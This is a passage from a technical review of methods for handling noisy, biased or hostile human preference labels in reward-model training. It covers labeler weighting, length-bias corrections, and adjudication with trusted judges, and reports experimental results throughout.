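It is less clear that the gain came from identifying the better labelers. RGPO also discarded many more unclear pairs, classifying 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a method that weighted everyone equally. Dropping the pairs on which labelers said they were least confident raised the win rate only to 36.1%, which suggests that discarding unclear pairs does not fully explain the gain. But RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its labelers. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, and the win rate still rose from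 28.8% to 31.8%. They argue that the positions differ systematically in how they score answers, but a similar gain without labelers' identities suggests that much of the benefit may have another source.

### Rating scales and leanings

Two labelers can agree about an answer but give it different scores, because one rarely goes above 70 and the other rarely goes below it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a slope and a baseline for each labeler:

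$$\text{labeler's score} = \text{slope} \times \text{reward model's score} + \text{baseline}$$

Estimates from a few scores are erratic, so PEBS moves each one toward the average labeler's. The weight on the labeler's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across labelers and $V$ is the sampling variance of this labeler's estimate. If the two are equal, PEBS goes halfway to the average.

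Raj tested this on 1,394 real labelers in PRISM. Compared with using the same slope and baseline for everybody, it reduced the typical error in predicting their scores, out of 100, from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Adjusting only the baselines reduced the error by 7.5%. On PluriHarms the error fell by 9.7%. The method needed at least five scores per labeler to be worth using.

PEBS doesn't overrule labelers. As long as the slope is positive, a higher score from the reward model means a higher predicted score from the labeler, so the predicted winner of each pair stays the same. In Raj's test, the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.3% with or without the individual adjustments. The method can stop a generous labeler's scores from counting for more than a strict labeler's, but it can't correct a preference for long answers.

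BA-DPO, the method with which Ferrara and colleagues reduced the lengthening of answers on MultiPref, estimates each labeler's leaning toward a feature that the developer names. Write $f$ for whether an answer has the feature (1 or 0) and $\theta_k$ for the leaning of labeler $k$. Then

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

Suppose Dev's leaning toward long answers is 1, and the two answers currently have equal scores. The model then assigns a 73% probability to Dev choosing the long answer. If he does, training raises that answer's score with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.73 for the short answer if he chooses that instead. Ordinary training would use a strength of 0.5 in either case. If Dev does choose the long answer 73% of the time, these effects cancel out on average and the model learns no reward for length. When both answers are long or both are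 short, Dev's label has its usual effect.

In a test with 60 simulated labelers, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. On average, the labelers favored women's names and names common among Black Americans. Ordinary DPO raised the share of women's names in a small model's signatures from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO left it at about 55%. Across gender and race in two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused.

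The estimates of individual leanings were also accurate, correlating at 0.95 and 0.98 with the leanings the researchers had planted. Yet a simpler version with one leaning for the whole group produced almost the same policy. The policy receives no information about who will judge its answers, so it can learn only the leaning that labelers share. Individual estimates are still useful for predicting particular labelers' choices. One group of 20 leaned against the names common among Black Americans, and the single estimate predicted that group's votes on this feature no better than chance.

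### Reversing a hostile labeler

A labeler who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse their votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gave each labeler a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Training estimates the trust values and the reward model together. Trust should rise for a reliable labeler, move toward zero for one who clicks at random, and become negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. Labelers don't have to judge the same pairs, because their labels all train the same reward model.

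This method has the same ambiguity as the square root in the Dawid–Skene calculation. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward model that values exactly the wrong things fits the labels just as well as the correct one. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting all the scores at zero and trusting everyone equally, so that the majority determines which way the scores first move.

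All of the labelers were simulated. With three reliable labelers and one hostile one, training found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeler and three hostile ones, it never did and reversed the reliable labeler's votes. With the reliable majority, training found the right direction in only 36% of runs when it started from large random scores. In a test with ten labelers, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered hostile ones.

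The researchers also trained policies for simulated robots. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a goal, their method succeeded about 85% of the time when one in four labelers was hostile. The best alternative succeeded roughly half as often, and ordinary training almost never did. A hostile labeler could be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the policy scored 263 with two reliable and three random labelers, and 533 when a hostile labeler replaced one of the random ones.

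Labelers who reverse everything are probably rare. Of Raj's 1,394 real labelers, only one had a negative slope after adjustment, although moving the estimates toward the average could have hidden others. A single trust value also can't correct a bias such as a preference for long answers. A labeler with that bias still agrees with careful labelers on many pairs, and the trust value can't reverse their votes on length while keeping their votes on accuracy. If most labelers share the bias, the rule that the majority sets the direction favors it.

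### Unusual values can look like errors

The main objection to these methods is that they can mistake unusual values for errors. Suppose Farid judges carefully but disagrees with most labelers about loyalty and privacy, which matter in 30% of the pairs. Gail shares the majority's values but clicks carelessly and gets 30% of the pairs wrong. If the majority's verdict counts as the truth, both are right 70% of the time. Giving them both less weight would remove Farid's point of view along with the noise from Gail's errors.

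The methods would treat someone who consistently prefers what others reject in different ways.

| Method | Estimate for each labeler | Labelers in the tests | Effect on a consistent dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | Error table and reliability | Real | Votes count for little, or as evidence for the opposite answer |
| PEBS | Slope and baseline | Real | Estimates move toward the average, especially with few scores |
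| BA-DPO | Leaning toward a named feature | Simulated and real | The leaning counts as bias, but other judgments keep their weight |
| Signed trust | Trust, positive or negative | Simulated | Training reverses the votes |

Signed trust is the riskiest, because it would train the policy to do the opposite of what the dissenter wants. Huang and colleagues say the "true preference" in RGPO is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But the error table still counts every departure from that summary as an error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that Dawid–Skene's assumption of one true answer conflicts with training a model to predict how labelers split, though it notes that the algorithm is working as intended.

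Giving some labelers less weight can also change the combined verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these verdicts depend on how consistent the labelers are. Raj warns that PEBS moves its estimates furthest toward the average for labelers with few scores, and that these labelers may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of labelers and worsened them for 28.1%. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority labelers when extreme views matter to a decision.

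One reply is to **train a reward model for each person**, which avoids having to decide whether Farid is wrong. But Farid's model would learn his mistakes along with his values, and it would need many labels from him. Raj cites a benchmark on which the best reward models correctly predict individual users' preferences only 75.9% of the time. A policy that serves everyone would still need a rule for combining the models. Sorting people into a few types requires less data but can also fail. Ferrara and colleagues tried such a method on their three groups of 20 simulated labelers, and it put 54 to 58 of the 60 into a single type.

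**Trusted items**, which are pairs with checkable answers such as drug doses, are a better way to distinguish Farid from Gail. The developer mixes them in with the other pairs and grades labelers on them instead of on how often they agree with one another. Farid would do well and Gail would not. Trusted items would also have corrected the estimates for Clara, Dev and Erin. On 20 pairs where the shorter answer is known to be better, Clara would get about 18 right, while Dev and Erin would get about 2 each. But someone who is careful about doses can still be careless about tone, and trusted items can't show whether Farid is right about loyalty.

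A developer can also **model the bias by feature**, as BA-DPO does. If Farid prefers short answers, the method estimates his leaning on length and still gives full weight to his judgments between answers of similar length. This is much less drastic than treating all his judgments as unreliable. The developer still has to decide whether the leaning is a bias, and Ferrara and colleagues say that this decision should involve the people it affects.

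These replies work best for questions of fact, such as doses, where a low reliability score is fair if it comes from checked answers. On questions about loyalty or privacy, agreement with the majority doesn't measure reliability, and the moral case for keeping dissent in the data applies. A developer with both kinds of question should estimate reliability on the factual ones and not use it to weight labels on the others.

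### Many datasets don't identify their labelers

A developer relying on public data often can't use these methods in full. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets that identify labelers, and Huang and colleagues found very few with several labels per pair. Dawid–Skene needs both, while the signed-trust method can work with one label per pair. However, Hosseini and colleagues proved that the labels determine the trust values, up to a common scale and sign, only for labelers whose pairs overlap.

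A company that collects its own labels can record who gave each one and have several people judge some of the same pairs. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the resulting estimates of each labeler's bias as personal data.

Without knowing who gave each label, a developer can't find a careless or hostile individual, but can still correct a leaning that labelers share. On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed 45% of the extra length from a small model's answers when it used one leaning for all labelers, and 51% when it used a separate leaning for each. On a larger model, it removed 50% and 46%, respectively. These differences are within the margins of error, so knowing who the labelers were made no clear difference to the correction for length.

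## Remove a known bias from the reward

A developer who knows which feature biases labelers can correct for the bias without knowing which labelers have it. The developer can remove the feature's effect from the reward model's scores, or train the reward model to stop relying on the feature. Researchers have tried this most often with response length. The developer still has to decide how much of the labelers' preference for the feature is a mistake, since the labels can't show that.

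### Subtract a length term

The simplest correction charges each answer for its length:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested this with $\alpha$ at 0.001 per character. Suppose two answers contain the same information, but the short one has 400 characters and scores 1.0, while the long one has 1,200 characters and scores 1.5. The corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the short answer now scores higher. If half of the starting policy's answers are long, training at a strength of 4 would raise that share to 88% with the original scores and lower it to 23% with the corrected ones. A rate of 0.000625 would exactly cancel the long answer's 0.5-point advantage and leave the share at 50%. Whatever the rate, the penalty is the same whether the extra 800 characters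 are repetition or warnings about a medicine.

A more flexible version, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a curve to the scores at different lengths and subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues compared both corrections on two benchmarks, using FsfairX, a public reward model. The table shows the share of pairs on which FsfairX picked the right answer.

| Correction | Longer answer is right | Shorter answer is right | More elaborately styled answer is right | Plainer answer is right |
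|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed rate per character | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted curve | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

Both corrections helped when the shorter or plainer answer was right and hurt when it wasn't. On the benchmark in the last two columns, the fitted curve made a reward model that had favored elaborate style penalize it instead, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

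Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training pairs for a policy. With the fixed rate, the policy's answers were about a fifth shorter than with the uncorrected FsfairX. Its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 37.8% to 44.0%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%. We can't tell from these figures whether the policy improved, because that depends on whether the judge was right to favor longer answers.

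### Give length its own output

The developer can also build a reward model with two outputs and train their sum to predict the labels. Extra loss terms push one output to follow response length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other, which should reflect everything else the labelers cared about.

Lamparth and colleagues review two methods of this kind. One, called ODIN, reduced the remaining output's correlation with length to near zero and kept most of its accuracy. Policies trained on it scored better than ordinary ones at the same length. The other uses a small separate model to capture the effect of length, and human judges preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one 57% of the time. Later attempts to reproduce ODIN's benefits were less successful. In one, a judge preferred the ODIN policy on 28% of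 prompts and the ordinary policy on 31%, though ODIN's answers were shorter.

Anyone using these methods still has to decide how to handle the correlation between length and quality. If thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model whose output is unrelated to length can't fully reward thoroughness.

### Remove a direction from the model's representation

Before it produces a score, a reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a bias and removed it. For length, the method works as follows:

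1. Collect pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one verbose.
2. Average the representations of the verbose answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $p$.
3. For every new answer with representation $h$, remove the part that lies along $p$ before computing the score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, with weights $w$, this subtracts $(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$ from the score. The method is then another penalty, but it uses the reward model's own measure of verbosity instead of a character count. The penalty becomes a bonus if the reward model had been giving verbose answers lower scores.

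The researchers tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, which averaged 477 words and was nearly three times as long as the concise one. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse when it was verbose, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer instead. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases.

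The same method reduced the reward models' bias against uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they could rank correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they would have ranked incorrectly. The method also reduced a bias toward options in particular positions in three of the models.

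A developer has to tune the strength of the removal for each reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward model's accuracy and its preference for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. For one model, full removal of the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced it to 0.01. For another, half-strength removal raised it from 0.27 to 0.33, but full removal reduced it to 0.10.

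Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the uncertainty correction. The researchers describe this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, which is about the spread among the five best models on that benchmark.

Sycophancy persisted. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself and added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. An answer that agrees with a correct user is also accurate, so the direction contains information that the reward model needs. The agreement penalty has the same problem, since it works only if the developer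 knows when the user is wrong.

All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.4 in some cases. Fein and colleagues think this preference is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

Shinoda and colleagues tried a more targeted version of the method. They found the units in a reward model whose activity most closely tracked length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features, and fixed those units at their median values. This affected less than 2% of the units and mostly avoided the losses in the table above, but it produced little of the gain. FsfairX's accuracy when the shorter answer was right rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

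### Is it the labelers' bias or the reward model's?

These methods all change the reward model, but the bias may not come from the labelers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this by comparing reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

To make each pair, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, such as padding, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any quirk that rewriting introduces should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

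Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon and about 15% for list formatting. On average, the reward models favored the features (a correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and their choices), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

However, the 39.4% conflict rate combines two kinds of disagreement. A reward model can choose a feature more often than people do, or it can choose it equally often but in different pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, yet they conflicted with the majority on about 40% of the sycophancy pairs. Two judges who each chose it at random half the time would conflict on 50%. The difference in how often reward models and people chose a feature is a better measure of exaggeration, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points.

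So some of the bias that developers blame on labelers comes from the reward model exaggerating the labelers' preferences, and correcting the exaggeration restores their judgment. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, but the reward model predicts 80%. The model's scores for the two answers differ by 1.39, while the labelers' choices justify a difference of only 0.20. Subtracting 1.19 from the longer answer's score makes the reward model agree with the labelers, so the developer doesn't have to argue that they were wrong. The developer would overrule them only by subtracting the remaining 0.20 as well.

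This reasoning is weaker if the controlled pairs change how people judge. Different people judged the controlled pairs and labeled the training data. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had the feature, labelers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time and the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. If so, the controlled judgments are closer to what the labelers would choose on reflection than to their ordinary choices.

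The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer labeled as better. The new pairs train the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon, for example. They isolate the feature less strictly than the test pairs do, because the two answers also differ in quality.

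After this training, the average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the difference between how often the reward models and people chose the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so training them to favor these features less moved them away from the labelers. A developer should first measure which features the reward model favors more than people do, and correct only those.

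### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A correction can remove its target and still leave the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution", in which training stops exploiting the corrected feature and shifts toward another one that the reward model also overrates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama family with three settings of the penalty

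$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 4 | $\lambda$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
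| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and how often it is right. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at the higher setting, the policy got many more open-ended questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Training without a penalty didn't have this effect, so the penalty must have caused it. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the correction had worked.

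Most of the overconfidence came from accuracy falling by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. The policy's confidence also became a worse predictor of which of its answers were right.

The researchers' explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models already tend to score it lower, so a length penalty gives the policy another incentive to drop its caveats. This fits what Fein and colleagues found about uncertainty, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change. Losing caveats also doesn't by itself explain why the policy got more facts wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain too. With four runs per setting, accuracy at the higher penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%, and the changes at the lower penalty were at or near the limit of what the experiment could detect. Sycophancy didn't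 change significantly.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by measuring how often it picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection using any such score, even if they know the true quality of every answer.

A simplified version of their argument uses three features: length, confidence and quality. People value only quality, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. The developer subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality. Assume that each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers. Training at a strength of $\beta$ with the corrected score, rather than the original one, then changes the average answer by

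$$\text{change in confidence} = -\beta \times \text{corr}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})$$

$$\text{change in quality} = -\beta \times \text{corr}(\text{length}, \text{quality})$$

Rewarding length also favored any traits that were more common in the starting policy's longer answers. Taking the length term out of the reward also removes that effect. The table shows the results for four starting policies at a strength of 1.

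| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are the same in every row. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it, so adding more test answers or features wouldn't help.

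Fixed tests still have some use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard test correlated at 0.75 with best-of-N performance and at 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. A developer can also estimate the outcome of training by weighting each of the starting policy's answers by $e^{\beta r}$, as in the formula for the trained policy. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

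The researchers also applied the fitted-curve method, a published correction, to five reward models and showed that it can pass a fixed test but fail in use. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction did better on the same tests, though it also failed with one of the five models. Three of the researchers had helped develop that method, and the team ran the fitted curve at a single setting without tuning it for each reward model.

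### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. In five, the policy's answers got worse in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others reported better answers but didn't check a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on answer quality.

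The survey doesn't show that these methods failed, and some of the 12 may have succeeded completely. A method that improves answers overall can also be worth using despite a side effect. But none of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment, so they could easily have missed the same problem.

### Test the trained policy on several features

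The researchers' remedy is to test the policy as well as the reward model. A developer who wants to correct for length would do the following:

1. Train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, from the same starting policy. Best-of-N is a cheaper substitute for training.
2. Compare the quality of their answers, using a standard that doesn't come from the reward model.
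3. Compare their length, confidence and sycophancy, and any other feature that the correction might affect.
4. Repeat the test with a starting policy from a different family of models.
5. If quality has fallen, try weaker versions of the correction.

If a weaker correction improves on the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried information about quality, and the developer shouldn't remove it this way. The developer should also report how much the scores vary before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks all score differences weakens training, even if it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

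Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring quality and all the other unwanted features in both policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. In practice, the developer can measure only the features on its list, so it can rule out substitution only among those features. Step 2 is also difficult for open-ended answers. The researchers could use factual questions with known answers, but asking ordinary labelers, or an AI judge with the same preferences, which policy is better brings back the bias the developer was trying to remove.

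### When length is a merit

Corrections for length often go too far because long answers are sometimes better. Studies cited by Lamparth and colleagues find that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information. One of these studies also finds that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. A fixed penalty per token keeps growing after that point, so it can subtract more from a long answer's score than the length bias added.

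Some developers instead balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This discards useful evidence if longer answers deserve to win more often. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the human labels for general questions, their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another team using the same method and dataset found a drop of only 3.2 points, but its policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125 after. An AI judge preferred the ordinarily trained policy's answers on 45% of prompts and those of the policy trained with balanced data on 25%. On prompts where labelers wanted a longer answer, balancing and the two-output method each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

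Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Several of these models ended up penalizing correct answers for being long. On a broader set of answers, the method for removing length bias slightly raised the correlation between length and score in one of them, from 0.27 to 0.31. A developer who assumed that every reward model overrates length, and subtracted a length penalty from this model's scores, would have made its bias worse.

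Alternatively, the correction can depend on the prompt. The team that measured the 3.2-point drop built a reward model with a separate length output, but kept that output and learned from the labels how much weight to give it on each prompt. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than an ordinary one, 228 tokens compared with 261, and the AI judge preferred them 37% to 28%. This method can learn that people want a detailed answer about a difficult idea and a brief one about boiling an egg. But if labelers mistake length for content mainly on difficult questions, it will learn that mistake too. The developer would need trusted labels on those questions to find out whether this had happened.

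## Send suspect labels to better judges

A developer can get trusted labels through adjudication, which means sending a suspect label to another judge whose decision replaces it. The reward model may flag the label, but a person decides which answer is better. Adjudication costs far more than flipping labels automatically, but the developer can learn how often the labelers and the reward model are wrong about the same pair, if it picks the right pairs and judges.

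### Which pairs to send

The obvious labels to send to better judges are those on pairs where a model is unsure or contradicts the label. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and people judged the 280 on which the system was least confident. A majority vote of people was right on 71.3% of those 280, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so using the people's votes there raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

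This worked because the system's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of tasks, such as detecting deception. There, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, and sending its less confident answers to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 260 setups for choosing between people's answers and an AI's. On average, these did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each setup after seeing the results.

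A developer with several labels per pair can instead send better judges the pairs on which labelers disagree. Some of these pairs involve careless mistakes or hard questions, but in others, like the two answers about gold and silver necklaces, nobody is wrong. Judges therefore need to be able to say that neither answer is better, or a single verdict will hide a legitimate disagreement.

Neither kind of flag can catch an error that the labelers and the reward model share. Suppose 10,000 labels include 1,000 scattered slips and 1,000 cases where labelers wrongly chose a flattering answer. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score flattery highly. It contradicts 900 labels, of which 800 are slips and 100 are correct. Judges review all 900 and fix the 800 slips. The error rate falls from 20% to 12%, but all 1,000 flattering errors remain, and another round of flagging won't catch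 them because the reward model's scores match those labels.

The developer therefore also has to send the judges some pairs chosen at random. If the judges review 300 of the 9,100 unflagged pairs and don't share the labelers' liking for flattery, they should find about 40 errors, including about 33 where the label favors the flattering answer. That is too few corrections to change the reward model much, but enough to show the developer that the labels are biased toward flattery.

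### Correct 10,000 labels with 500 judgments

A random sample can also show how large a bias is. Suppose a developer has 10,000 ordinary labels on pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, and 62% of the labels favor the longer answer. Better judges decide 500 of the pairs, drawn at random, and favor the longer answer 8 points less often than the ordinary labels on those same 500 pairs did. The corrected share is

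$$62\% + (\text{judges' share} - \text{labelers' share, same 500 pairs}) = 62\% - 8\% = 54\%$$

Comparing the two groups on the same pairs removes much of the effect of which pairs were sampled. If the sample happens to include many pairs where the longer answer is clearly better, both shares rise and the difference between them changes little.

The margin of error depends on how often the judges and labelers disagree, which the 8 points don't reveal. Score each of the 500 pairs −1 if the judge switched from the longer answer to the shorter one, +1 for the opposite switch, and 0 if they agreed. The average score is −0.08. Squaring the scores turns every disagreement into a 1, so if $q$ is the share of pairs with a disagreement, the variance of the scores is $q - 0.08^2$. Suppose the judges made 70 switches toward the shorter answer and 30 toward the longer one, so that $q$ is 0.20. Then

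$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.08^2}{500}} \approx 0.040$$

The corrected share is 54%, give or take 4 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 judgments. A million ordinary labels would reduce the margin only to 3.9 points, while 2,000 judgments would reduce it to 2.2.

The ordinary labels help only if they agree with the judges fairly often. The 500 judgments alone would give a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding the ordinary labels reduces it to 2.8 points if labelers and judges disagree on 10% of pairs, but increases it to 4.8 points if they disagree on 30%, in which case the developer would do better to ignore the ordinary labels.

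If the answers in each pair are otherwise equally good, the labelers' 62% share for the longer answer corresponds to a score gap of 0.49, and the judges' 54% share corresponds to a gap of 0.16. By the judges' standard, about two-thirds of the labelers' preference for length is bias, and the developer could subtract 0.33 from the longer answer's score. At a training strength of 4, a policy that starts with half its answers long would then end with about 66% long instead of 88%. The margin of error still matters, because the policy would end with 50% long answers if the judges' share were 50%, and 78% if it were 58%.

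None of this identifies which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong. It also fails if the reward model flagged the 500 pairs, because the 8 points would then describe only flagged pairs.

### Build the correction into training

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this calculation at every step of training. Their trusted labels come from people and their plentiful ones from AI models, but the mathematics is the same if the trusted labels come from judges and the plentiful ones from ordinary labelers. At each step, the method works out how three sets of labels would change the model. Write $g_{\text{trusted}}$ for the change that the trusted labels call for, $g_{\text{same}}$ for the change from ordinary labels on the same pairs, and $g_{\text{all}}$ for the change from ordinary labels on the large pool. The model then moves by

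$$g_{\text{same}} + a\,(g_{\text{trusted}} - g_{\text{same}}) + b\,(g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{same}})$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, this becomes $g_{\text{all}} + (g_{\text{trusted}} - g_{\text{same}})$, which has the same form as 62% minus 8%. Earlier methods keep $a$ at 1 so that no bias remains on average. ABC-Align deliberately leaves a fraction $1-a$ of the bias in place by letting $a$ fall below 1, because a correction from a small sample is noisy.

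In the length example, if $b$ stays at 1, the average squared error is smallest when

$$a = \frac{0.08^2}{0.08^2 + (q - 0.08^2)/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of adjudicated pairs. With 500 pairs, $a$ is 0.94, so the developer should apply nearly the whole correction. With only 20 pairs, $a$ is 0.40, and the developer should subtract about 3 points instead of 8. Nobody knows the true bias in advance, so ABC-Align estimates what it needs and adjusts $a$ and $b$ as training proceeds.

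Frankel and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter reward model with trusted labels for 5% of the pairs. The other labels came from weaker AI models, which disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting. The table shows how often the reward model then agreed with held-out labels.

| AI labels' agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Earlier method, $a$ = 1 | ABC-Align |
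|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, including the last, where the extra labels came from an untrained model and agreed with people no more often than a coin toss would. It still beat training on the trusted labels alone by 5 points in that row, so some of its advantage must come from something other than the information in the extra labels, perhaps from steadier training. The experiment also took the labels in an existing dataset as the truth, so a bias in that dataset would appear in both the trusted labels and the test.

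### RLTHF and its corrected truth

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, spend human effort only on the pairs where a reward model expects errors. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the developer sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. The developer keeps the labels with the strongest agreement, flips those with the strongest disagreement, and asks people to judge the next most doubtful pairs.
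4. The reward model trains again on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times. The process then repeats.

On Anthropic's dataset, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels on 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On OpenAI's summarization data, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first dataset and 5.3 times as large on the second. In a test that started from a weaker AI labeler, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with human labels.

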